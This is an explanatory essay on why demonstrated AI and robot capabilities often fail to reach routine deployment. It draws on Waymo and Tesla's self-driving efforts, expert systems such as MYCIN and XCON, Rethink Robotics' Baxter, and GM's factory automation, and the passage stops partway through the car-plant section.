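# Why Capability Demonstrations Fail to Become Deployment, from Industrial Robots to Autonomous Vehicles

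## What does a demonstration show, and what does deployment demand?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots have often performed a task impressively in front of an audience years before anyone relied on them for it. Some reached ordinary use much later than their audiences expected, some ended up doing a smaller job than the one demonstrated, and some never found users. This gap matters outside engineering because a demonstration is often the earliest public evidence of what a technology can do, and many forecasts of how soon AI will change work and the economy start from such evidence.

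In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy describes an early ride in a self-driving car that drove around Palo Alto, California, without a mistake. The car belonged to Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009. Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thought the technology was very close. He dates the ride to "2014 or something like that" but also to the time when he was joining Tesla, which was 2017. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, and then only in Phoenix, Arizona (Waymo, 2020). Selected riders in Palo Alto got access in March 2025 (9to5Google, *Waymo One coming next to Silicon Valley*, 2025), eight to eleven years after Karpathy's ride.

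### From invention to diffusion

A *demonstration* shows that a system can do a task at least once, under conditions its makers chose or knew in advance. *Deployment* is routine use by people who did not build the system, for real work where failures have consequences. A *pilot* usually comes between the two. It is a trial with real users in which the makers limit who takes part and where, and stay close enough to step in. *Diffusion* is the spread of a deployed technology through firms, sectors and countries.

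Waymo's pilot in Phoenix began in 2017. In 2020, before the service opened to the public, 5 to 10 percent of its rides had no driver, and the passengers on those rides had signed non-disclosure agreements, so any problems stayed private. Waymo lost that protection with public deployment. Diffusion then exposed the cars to conditions they had not met in Phoenix. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was putting cars into 15 US cities, and that they kept running into situations they weren't prepared for.

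A deployed robot has to work without its makers there to help. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* contrasts the laboratory, where graduate students "nurse the robot through the demonstration", with the customer's building, where none of the robot's designers are present on the 8,354th attempt. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, adds that a robot must also stay out of people's way, which a score on the task itself would not measure. A hospital robot that carries dirty sheets and dishes can complete its errand correctly and still block the lift, or block nurses pushing a critically ill patient to treatment.

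Brooks is also cautious in his own work. His current company, Robust.AI, makes warehouse robots, and *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) lists when each of their capabilities became dependable. Planning a path across a flat map was ready twenty years ago, but building the map from camera images fully matured only in the last three years. A separate list of capabilities still "coming along" includes hands with a tenth of human dexterity.

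In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process at different points. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the social process through which adoption increases. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden increase in use. Most demonstrations belong to invention or early innovation, and they provide almost no information about adoption because no outsider has yet had to decide whether to use the technology.

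Even a count of adopters can overstate how much people use a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

The stages also feed back into one another, which is one reason a developer cannot skip to the last one. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data, which improved the software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

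Buyers of expensive hardware have long used a finer scale, NASA's technology readiness levels, which *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) applies to AI. The levels run from 1, where researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, to 9, where the system has succeeded in actual missions. At level 6 a prototype works in a "relevant" environment, and at level 7 it works in the environment where people will use it. Mistaking level 6 for level 7 has cost a good deal of money. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, examined military technologies that their programmes had assumed to be at level 7 when they were at level 6, and found that 60 percent of the cost growth came after the move into production.

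Cummings placed self-driving cars at readiness level 6 in the spring of 2021, some months after Waymo had opened its Phoenix service to the public. These facts are compatible because Cummings was assessing the cars against snow, rain, low sun and faded lane markings, while Waymo had chosen a desert city and kept its service there. A readiness level is meaningful only for a specific job in a specific place, and many disputes about whether a technology "works" arise because the speakers have different jobs in mind.

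### How a demonstration overstates readiness

Makers choose the conditions of a demonstration, and they choose ones that suit the system. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a tagline claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (Claims Journal, 2023) reports later sworn testimony about the production from Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software. Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers took control during test runs, and a car hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the intent was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy at the time. Many respectable demonstrations have the same purpose, but Tesla's viewers had no way of knowing that this was the purpose of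 the video.

Developers can unintentionally narrow the conditions even in a formal test. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the tool looked accurate in the company's internal validation. But one of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data included evidence of the diagnosis the tool was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in working hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

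Hidden people can also do part of the machine's work in a demonstration. Cummings mentions "Wizard of Oz" techniques, in which humans pretend to be the AI, and Brooks complains of robot videos in which a person steers the machine remotely. This help can continue after launch. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks asserted in 2024 that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes, and that each customer in one retailer's checkout-free shops had required an hour or more of remote workers' time. He gives no source for either figure.

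Waymo's later numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim about cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer the cars' requests for help but do not drive them. If half the fleet were on the road and each car needed help every two minutes, each staff member would average more than ten requests a minute. The true rate in 2026 must have been far lower, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven self-driving companies it asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

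A service can rely on human help and still count as deployed. Many useful machines have a person nearby to step in when something goes wrong. But a performance with a helper looks the same as one without, even though the two would cost very different amounts to repeat a million times.

A recording also shows only a single success, and Brooks points out that robot videos come with no data on how many takes they needed. A robot that succeeds on one attempt in five has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and the public sees only the successful take. Karpathy's ride was better evidence than a video, since he was in the car. Still, a car that made a mistake on one trip in ten would give nine out of ten visitors a flawless drive. Deployment depends on *reliability*, the share of attempts in which a system succeeds over the full range of real conditions, and one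 good ride rules out only very low reliability.

Even if the makers disclose everything, including the route, the helpers and the number of takes, viewers can still mistake performance for competence, an error Brooks (2017) described in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. People judge one another's abilities by extrapolation. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us confident directions in our own language, we assume that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus. We are usually right, because in people such abilities come together. Observers extrapolate in the same way about machines. Brooks's example was software that labelled a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one, but the labelling software of 2017 could not accept such questions as input.

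That example is out of date. Models that accept both pictures and text now answer such questions easily, so a single system has many of the abilities that Brooks found missing. A weaker form of his argument still holds. Inferring competence from performance is sound to the extent that abilities cluster in the machine as they do in people, which has to be checked for each system. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more recent example. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The exam relies heavily on subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and tests much less of the judgment needed to prepare a legal filing. The score is a better guide to a human candidate's competence, because someone who has learned that much law has generally picked up other abilities along the way.

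People tend to make the same inference from a robot's body. Nobody expects the Roomba, a flat disc with a handle, to climb stairs, but a buyer may expect a robot with a head and two arms to do whatever people do with theirs.

### Four outcomes

Saying that a demonstrated technology "failed" can mean at least four things. It may never have entered routine use, like MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics. Its users may have abandoned it after relying on it for years, as happened with XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1980s. It may have found a narrower role, like the software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms but leaves the reading to a radiologist. Or it may have come into use late, as driverless taxis did.

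The forecaster has made a different mistake in each case. If the technology arrived late, the forecaster was right about the direction but wrong about the date. If it settled into a narrower role, the forecaster may have got the date about right but badly misjudged the size of the effect, which matters more to anyone estimating effects on jobs or output. If it was abandoned, the adoption figures would have seemed to confirm the forecast for some years.

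The label also depends on when someone applies it. The United States began launching its Global Positioning System satellites in 1978 to help the military place bombs precisely. Brooks recounts that the programme was repeatedly close to cancellation, and that the armed forces did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. An observer in 1990 could reasonably have written it off. It now also helps keep the US electrical grid synchronised, a use its designers never considered. Any tally of failed demonstrations will therefore include some that are only late, and is likely to include more of them if the demonstrations are recent.

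### Technical and external obstacles

An *obstacle* is anything that keeps a demonstrated capability from coming into routine use. A *technical obstacle* is a shortfall in the system that better AI or hardware could remove, such as poor reliability, low speed or an inability to cope with new conditions. An *external obstacle* is a cause of delay outside the system, such as law, insurance, cost, the organisation of work or weak demand. Karpathy's examples of external obstacles include legal liability, insurance and the people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

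In factories, existing control systems can delay deployment, and a better production-planning algorithm does not make them any faster to change. Brooks observed in 2017 that even brand-new plants ran on programmable logic controllers, which were introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays and which technicians still programmed as though they were relays. Changing the flow of control in most factories took weeks of consultants' time, and then teams of tradespeople had to do the rewiring. One major manufacturer told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

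Better AI removes technical obstacles directly, but its effect on external ones depends on their cause. An insurer that charges a high premium because cars crash will lower it once the cars have driven enough miles to show that they crash less. Regulators move slowly on medical software partly because complex models fail in ways that are hard to anticipate, so they might approve a model faster if its failures were easier to predict. Some of the delay comes from the time an organisation needs to learn its own job. In *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), Waymo credited its public launch to more than a decade of developing safety practices as well as to the driving system.

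This may apply less to AI that is only software. Karpathy grants that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even when a company releases a free product to everyone overnight, people take time to change their working habits around it. Either way, a forecaster has to decide whether the obstacles holding a technology back are technical or external. Someone who mistakes an external delay for a technical one will expect the next model to end it, and will probably be too early again. The opposite mistake leads to forecasts that are too late, because one good release can fix a technical shortfall that looked like institutional inertia. For cars, part of the delay is external. If a flawless driving program appeared tomorrow, most vehicles on the road could not run it, and Brooks expected many of the cars that people were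 buying in 2017 to still be in use in 2040.

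## Why did expert systems match specialists and still fall out of use?

An *expert system* is a program that applies a human specialist's knowledge to a narrow task, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking a computer order. Expert systems were among the first AI programs that companies bought, mostly in the 1980s. Some did as well as specialists in careful tests, but most of the early commercial systems were out of use within a few years. Some of the tests were strict, so staged demonstrations cannot explain why the systems fell out of use.

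### Rules, inference and certainty

Most expert systems store the specialist's knowledge as IF-THEN rules in a *knowledge base*. A separate program, the *inference engine*, works out which rules apply to a case and draws the conclusions. This separation was much of the appeal because, in principle, a developer could extend the system to cover something new by adding a rule, without changing the engine.

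MYCIN, Stanford's program for advising on antibiotics, worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism behind an infection, it collected the rules whose conclusions identified an organism. It then tried to establish each condition of those rules from other rules, and generally prompted the physician only when the rules gave no answer.

A rule in MYCIN's style might be: if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium. The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

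Suppose the physician is sure about the sterile site (1.0), nearly sure about the bloodstream infection (0.9) and less sure about the gut (0.6). The engine takes the lowest of these values, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.7 to get 0.42. If another rule also supports *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.5, the engine adds half of the difference between 0.42 and 1: 0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71. The factors came from specialists' judgement rather than counts of patients, so the result is not a probability, although it looks like one.

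Developers had to get an expert system's rules from specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with naming this work *knowledge engineering*. It was slow because specialists know a good deal that they cannot list on request, and developers came to call this the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, MYCIN's rules were hard to set up, and when the program reached a wrong conclusion, it was hard to trace the rules responsible. MYCIN's developers eventually built a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help clinicians find and correct MYCIN's faulty rules.

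Hand-written rules are also *brittle*. They can work well on the cases their authors foresaw and fail badly on cases slightly outside that range, often with no warning to the user.

### MYCIN on paper and on the ward

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the best-known test of MYCIN. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs for every case, working from a detailed written summary. The researchers added the treatment that the patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all ten without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

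The judges found 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, averaging 55.5, and the student scored 30. The judges often disagreed with one another, which helps explain why even the best score was only 65 percent. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN recommended. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

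MYCIN also led only narrowly, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 to the best faculty member's 50. Because there were only ten cases, this is good evidence that the program matched the specialists, but not that it surpassed them. Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified. MYCIN's prescriptions would have worked in all ten cases, as would those of three faculty members and the physicians who had treated the patients. Those physicians had often prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. MYCIN's main benefit to that hospital would therefore have been narrower prescriptions, which reduce side effects but are less urgent than preventing missed diagnoses.

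MYCIN never went into routine use on hospital wards. In the evaluation, people had already gathered and written up the facts of each case. On a ward, the physician would have had to gather the facts and type them in. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the program printing questions and the user typing a reply to each. A consultation could take half an hour or more. The program also ran on a large shared computer with no link to the hospital's records, so physicians would have had to retype laboratory results.

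It was also unclear who would be responsible if a patient died after a physician followed or overruled the program's advice. Yu and colleagues left open questions about the program's legal implications, its cost, its acceptability to physicians and its effect on patients.

A hospital would also have needed people to keep the rules current. In one of the ten cases, the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. MYCIN's rules included it because the developers updated them frequently. The evaluation therefore measured the program while a research team was maintaining it, and an ordinary hospital would not have had such a team.

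### An accurate program in ordinary hospitals

A British program, developed by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal of the University of Leeds, was used much more widely in hospitals than MYCIN. It applied Bayes's theorem to records of earlier patients instead of following hand-written rules. It started from how common each disease was among those patients, adjusted that for how often each of the new patient's symptoms had occurred with the disease, and ranked the diseases by the resulting probability. The program is a useful comparison with MYCIN because any trouble it had in hospitals cannot have come from the work of writing rules.

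In 1971, de Dombal's team ran the program on 304 patients admitted to a surgical unit in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. The program's top choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8 percent of cases, against 79.6 percent for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. It correctly classified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. But it could choose among only seven diagnoses, so it could not correctly diagnose the eight patients who had something else, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst.

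The surgeons' decisions also improved during the trial. Over a longer series of 552 patients, the share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36 percent to 4 percent. After the trial closed in August 1972, it rose back towards its old level.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a trial of the program in eight hospitals across England, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Where doctors ran the program, its top choice was right in only 68.2 percent of cases. Doctors tended not to run it when the diagnosis was obvious, which made the remaining cases harder, but including the obvious ones raised its accuracy only to just over 70 percent. A more likely cause of the low accuracy is the information the program received. In Leeds it had worked from the findings of registrars, who are fairly experienced, while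 most of the doctors in the later trial were juniors. The program calculated from the doctor's examination, so it could not correct a poor one. Programs that read medical scans later lost accuracy in new hospitals too, though for different reasons.

Despite this drop, the junior doctors did much better with the system than before it. Their first diagnoses were correct 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.6 percent, and the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell by about half. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues gave different groups of doctors different parts of the system to find out which part caused the improvement.

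| What the doctors had | First diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Neither form nor computer (before the trial) | 45.7% |
| A structured form for recording symptoms | 56.7% |
| The form and the computer | 64.8% |
| The form, the computer and feedback on their own results | 68% or more |

The form alone accounts for more than half of the gain from the form and computer together. It required inexperienced doctors to ask every relevant question and write down the answers, and a hospital could have had that benefit for only the cost of the paper. The computer seems to have added about eight points. The study compared different periods and groups of doctors without assigning patients at random, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors taking more care because they knew they were in a study.

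Use of the computer depended on extra staff. Where doctors in the trial were encouraged to use it, they ran it themselves in 44.5 percent of cases, and a research assistant ran it for them in another 29.6 percent. Three in ten users who answered a survey complained that it took too long when they were busy. The assistants, usually part-time, cost an average of £3,000 per hospital per year, more than the computer's one-off price of £2,500. Adams and colleagues recommended much wider use in the National Health Service, but the program did not become standard equipment there.

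### XCON's growing rule base

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of a computer from a long list, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to check that no essential part was missing and that the parts would work together, then decide where each one went in the cabinets. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for the job, first called R1 and later XCON.

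XCON worked forwards from the order to the finished layout. At each of roughly a thousand steps, it applied a rule whose conditions matched the current state of the layout. If several rules matched, it generally applied the most specific one.

McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes in unusual detail how an expert system went from demonstration to deployment. In April 1979, McDermott showed about 60 people at Digital a prototype with 250 rules, which could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had 750 rules, because special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. McDermott found the missing rules by showing the program's output to Digital's experts. When they spotted a mistake, they could explain what should have happened, and the conversation usually brought out several related rules they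 hadn't thought to mention.

The program also needed descriptions of all 420 parts then available for the computer model. No single source at Digital had them, and compiling them took about three months of one person's work. In a formal test that autumn, six experts checked the program's results for 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Regular use began in January 1980, only nine months after the demonstration.

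Part of this speed was luck, as McDermott acknowledges. The team had almost started with an older line of Digital computers that had more than ten times as many parts, and he thought that if it had, the company would probably never have adopted the program. He also reports that most of the effort was nontechnical and went into explaining to more and more people at Digital why the program suited the task and why they had to treat it differently from ordinary software.

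By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a later summary of the system.

Outsiders rarely saw what expert systems cost to maintain. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. His *R1 And Beyond* describes how Digital's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. To avoid a repeat, Digital set up a training programme for the staff who would support such systems, with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

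By then XCON had 2,500 rules, and it kept growing as Digital brought out new products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing a successor.

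Adding rules became difficult because of how the engine chose among them. A new rule for a special case overrode any more general rule that had handled it, so a developer had to know what else in the rule base the new rule would affect. McDermott had found additions straightforward at 750 rules, but at 6,200 no one person could easily keep track of their effects.

XCON was very probably still worth the money. If an engineer cost Digital $100,000 a year, $25 million would have paid for 250 of them for a year. But few organisations had a single narrow task worth that much, and a system that saved a company $200,000 a year could not have paid for even a small maintenance team.

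### What became of the others

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up the first wave of commercial systems, using a telephone survey to locate a substantial subset of those listed in a 1987 catalogue and collecting detailed information about each. About a third were still thriving in 1992. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. The market also disappointed investors, with sales reaching only about a tenth of the predicted $4 billion.

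Most of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic objectives. In Gill's analysis, they fell out of use mainly for managerial reasons: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

The survival rate for all expert systems may well have been lower, because the catalogue listed systems that companies had been willing to publicise. But ordinary business software also goes out of use, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how unusual it was to lose two thirds in five years. Expert systems did not vanish, and *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* lists 440 that published papers described as in use.

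The cosmetics company Mary Kay had a system of the kind Gill's findings describe. It chose packaging materials that would not react with the product, and it estimated costs. Graduate students built it for $11,000. It had about 40 rules, although one member of the packaging team had expected 500. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) reports that it cut about four weeks from a process that had taken six or more, and that none of the packages designed with it had a reported flaw. The team came to trust it so much that they met only to approve its recommendations.

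Then the director of package design, who had championed the system, left the company. Eventually the team needed to add new rules and found that nobody at Mary Kay knew how. They stopped using the system and went back to their meetings.

In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nokia engineers Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) look back at eight systems they had helped to build. One was meant to design radio circuits using rules collected from experienced engineers. A prototype was fairly easy to make, but keeping the rules up to date proved very hard, and engineers changed their goals mid-design in ways the rules could not handle. Only the graphical interface for drawing circuits survived. Another system, for designing cables, stayed in limited and mostly experimental use because its rules could not produce enough kinds of cables.

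### Brittle rules or a poor fit with work?

The technical explanation for this record is that hand-written rules were brittle and too expensive to acquire and maintain. The organisational explanation is that the systems did their jobs but fitted badly into people's work and depended on a few staff who eventually left.

Nokia's systems for designing circuits and cables support the technical explanation, since both fell short even with their developers nearby. MYCIN and the Leeds program fit the organisational explanation better. MYCIN's advice was good enough, and better rules would not have connected it to the laboratory or settled who was liable. The Leeds program had no hand-written rules to maintain, but busy doctors still often left it to an assistant.

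For commercial systems, Gill's survey seems to favour the organisational explanation, but its categories obscure part of the technical one. A developer's departure is a managerial problem that becomes fatal only if nobody else can change the system. Nobody else could, because the knowledge was written as rules that needed a specialist to edit them. Both explanations apply at Mary Kay, where the company neglected to train a successor and the program could not take in new knowledge without one. XCON's rules were far more demanding to maintain, but the system lasted because Digital was willing to pay for the staff.

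Some of the systems that Gill counted as managerial failures might therefore have survived if ordinary users could have corrected the software, or if it had learned from new cases by itself. Other systems would still have fallen out of use. Nurminen and colleagues describe a program that configured several hundred of Nokia's telephone exchanges during the 1990s. Nokia retired the program when its business in fixed exchanges declined.

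## Why did factories not buy Baxter?

Mary Kay lost its packaging system because nobody still at the company could edit the rules. The makers of Baxter, a two-armed factory robot launched in 2012, wanted its owners not to depend on specialists in this way. A worker could teach it a job by moving its arms by hand. Baxter attracted enormous publicity, but few factories bought one.

### What Rethink promised

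Brooks and Ann Whittaker founded the company behind Baxter in 2008 and later renamed it Rethink Robotics. According to *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018), it had raised $62 million by June 2012, before it had sold any robots, and eventually raised $149.5 million in all. The company released a smaller, one-armed robot called Sawyer in 2015 and closed on 3 October 2018.

Most factory robots at the time worked inside cages, because a fast, heavy arm can injure anyone it hits, and giving them a new task usually required a programmer. Rethink hoped to sell to small and medium-sized manufacturers, for whom cages and programmers were a serious expense. Baxter was one of the first *collaborative robots*, or cobots, which are safe enough to work beside people. A worker could teach it to pick objects off a conveyor belt by guiding its arm through the movement. Hauert (2018) recalls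 in *Rethink Robotics closes its doors* that people could also show Baxter an object to memorise, and that the facial expressions on its screen made teaching it intuitive.

Greg Selke, whose firm was the first to sell a Baxter, thought the robot really was safe and friendly. But demonstrating that it was safe and easy to teach showed viewers little about its speed or precision. *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, a history published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes a 2012 talk in which Brooks told engineers that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work. He argued that it made up for this because users could teach it new tasks faster than they could teach any other robot on the market. He said that whether buyers would come to care about that was "an unknown question".

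### A spring in every joint

In an ordinary robot arm, a motor turns a gearbox and the gearbox turns the joint. All three are stiff, so the joint goes where the motor puts it. Rethink used *series elastic actuators*, a design it licensed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which the gearbox winds a spring and the spring turns the joint.

The spring makes a collision less dangerous. Someone hit by a stiff arm has to stop the motor as well as the arm, and the gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. With a spring between the gearbox and the arm, the force on the person rises gradually, and the robot has more time to brake. The spring also serves as a force sensor, because its twist is proportional to the force on the joint. By measuring the twist, a robot can stop when it touches someone, or use touch to line up a circuit board on a testing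 device. Rethink also expected to save money, since the design allowed lighter motors and cheaper gearboxes.

But a spring that gives when the arm pushes against a person also gives under the weight of a part. Suppose, for illustration, that the shoulder spring has a stiffness of 800 newton-metres per radian. A 2-kilogram part held one metre from the shoulder exerts a torque of about 20 newton-metres, so the spring twists by 20/800 = 0.025 radians and the hand sags by 2.5 centimetres.

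Software can correct that sag by reading the twist and turning the motor a little further, but a moving arm is much harder to correct. An arm on a spring swings at a frequency of (1/2π)√(k/I), where k is the spring's stiffness and I is the arm's moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to start or stop the arm turning. If I is 5 kilogram-metres squared, the arm in this example swings about twice a second. The robot has to either wait for the swinging to die down after an abrupt stop above its target or approach the target slowly.

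The motor can work against the swing, but it acts on the arm only through the same spring, so its corrections take effect gradually. Errors in measuring the twist, or play in a cheap gearbox, also cause errors in the hand's position. A stiffer spring would reduce all these problems, but it would protect people less and require a hardware change. Ilian Bonev, a specialist in precision robotics, told Crowe that Rethink had probably spent too much effort trying to fix hardware problems with software.

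Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on Rethink's board, similarly told ASME that the hardware was cheaper but the software to compensate for it was more expensive, and that the company could not change the actuators without starting from scratch. Instead, it looked for work that needed less precision. That ruled out packaging and most assembly, leaving mainly *machine tending* (loading and unloading other machines).

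Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters in 2015 to tend its cutting machines. The robots missed their marks, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting.

### One distributor's record with two robots

Universal Robots, a Danish company founded in 2005, sold cobots to the same kind of manufacturer. Its arms were stiff like conventional industrial robots' arms, but smaller, slower and less powerful. Two sensors in each joint detected collisions, and the arm stopped within milliseconds. Universal therefore made its robots safe without giving up precision.

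By the end of 2015, Universal had sold more than 8,000 arms. Rethink had passed 1,000 sales that September, a good portion of them to universities. Part of the gap comes from Universal's head start, since it launched its first robot in 2008, but it sold more than 3,000 arms in 2015 alone. Price does not explain the gap, because Universal's robots cost almost twice as much. They started closer to $50,000, while Maeder put Sawyer at around $26,000 with accessories.

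Numatic Engineering, a Californian firm that sells and installs factory equipment, signed up with Rethink in 2013 and sold no robots in its first twelve months. After it became a distributor for Universal, it sold one robot in the first week, 18 in the first year and about 300 by late 2018. Numatic's president, Steve Leach, told Crowe that customers lost interest in Baxter after watching a demonstration. These customers had particular jobs in mind and could see that Baxter was not accurate or smooth enough to do them, whereas television audiences had seen it as a new kind of robot. Another distributor said that the springs even made it sound like a poor mechanism.

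Numatic's record is strong evidence because the salespeople were the same, although the cobot market was growing and Universal's robots may have benefited from arriving later. It doesn't isolate the effect of the springs, because the companies differed in other ways. Universal sold only the arm and made it easy to attach other firms' grippers and cameras, while Rethink sold a complete system that was hard to customise. When Cox Container in Alabama bought a Sawyer to pack plastic bottles, it had to get a local machine shop to make a gripper.

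Rethink had also misjudged how much its customers valued easy teaching. Maeder said that manufacturers seldom rearranged their production lines and cared little about how quickly they could retrain a robot. When orders fell for the part that Rapid-Line's Baxters handled, for example, the company sold the robots instead of teaching them another task. Of the four Rethink customers ASME interviewed, only Cox was still using its robot.

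### Baxter in the laboratory

Universities, by contrast, were delighted with Baxter. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, said everyone in robotics research either had a Baxter or had a friend with one. Ruzena Bajcsy used Baxters every week in a 150-student course at the University of California, Berkeley.

Baxter was safe to touch, which made it useful in a room full of beginners, and its two force-sensing arms gave researchers plenty to study. Because so many laboratories had the same robot, they could also build on each other's work. Most importantly, mistakes did little harm there. A student whose robot drops a block can try again and may learn from the failure, whereas a factory may have to stop a machine. The businessman who held the rights to the last 100 Baxters told Crowe that he had never tried to sell one to a manufacturer.

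### Was Rethink too early?

Crowe's account is based on interviews with a dozen former distributors and integrators, the firms that fit robots into a customer's production line. They had reasons to blame the product for poor sales, and Rethink did not respond to Crowe's questions about the actuators. But Maeder and Rapid-Line, who were in very different positions, also described a lack of precision. Maeder's testimony is especially credible because he had originally thought the springs were a good idea.

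MIT Technology Review's *The demise of Rethink Robotics* (2018) suggests instead that Rethink was too ambitious for the technology of the time and may have found too few companies willing to take a risk. In *Cobot Maker Rethink Robotics Shuts Down* (Demaitre, 2018), the analyst John Santagate says that later entrants learned from Rethink's experience and improved on its work with greater resources.

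Universal entered the cobot market earlier than Rethink and prospered, so the market was not too young for cobots in general. It is more plausible that it was too young for robots that adapt to their surroundings. Computer vision was weak in 2012. A better system could have watched Baxter's hand and steered it to the target, making precise joints less important, but the springs would still have limited how fast it could correct the hand. ASME reports that a Chinese company later backed out of buying Rethink because it feared the US government would object on security grounds. That bad luck helps explain why Rethink closed when it did, but not why it needed a buyer.

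The German automation firm Hahn Group bought Rethink's patents and technology. The brand later passed to United Robotics Group, which relaunched it in the United States in September 2024 with arms and mobile robots from a German start-up. *Rethink Robotics shuts down — again* (Demaitre, 2025) quotes the company's former chief executive as saying that the products weren't ready and that the group's investors withdrew their money. The second closure is therefore little evidence about Baxter's design.

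### Too many robots in car plants

Weak demand cannot explain why two car makers had trouble with robots, because each company wanted the automation and was paying for it.

General Motors (GM) spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, much of it on automation, to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. Its showcase plant, at Hamtramck in Detroit, opened in 1985. Press reports from the time describe robots there spraying paint on one another instead of on the cars. Meanwhile, GM and Toyota had reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture, with many of the workers GM had laid off and fairly little new automation.

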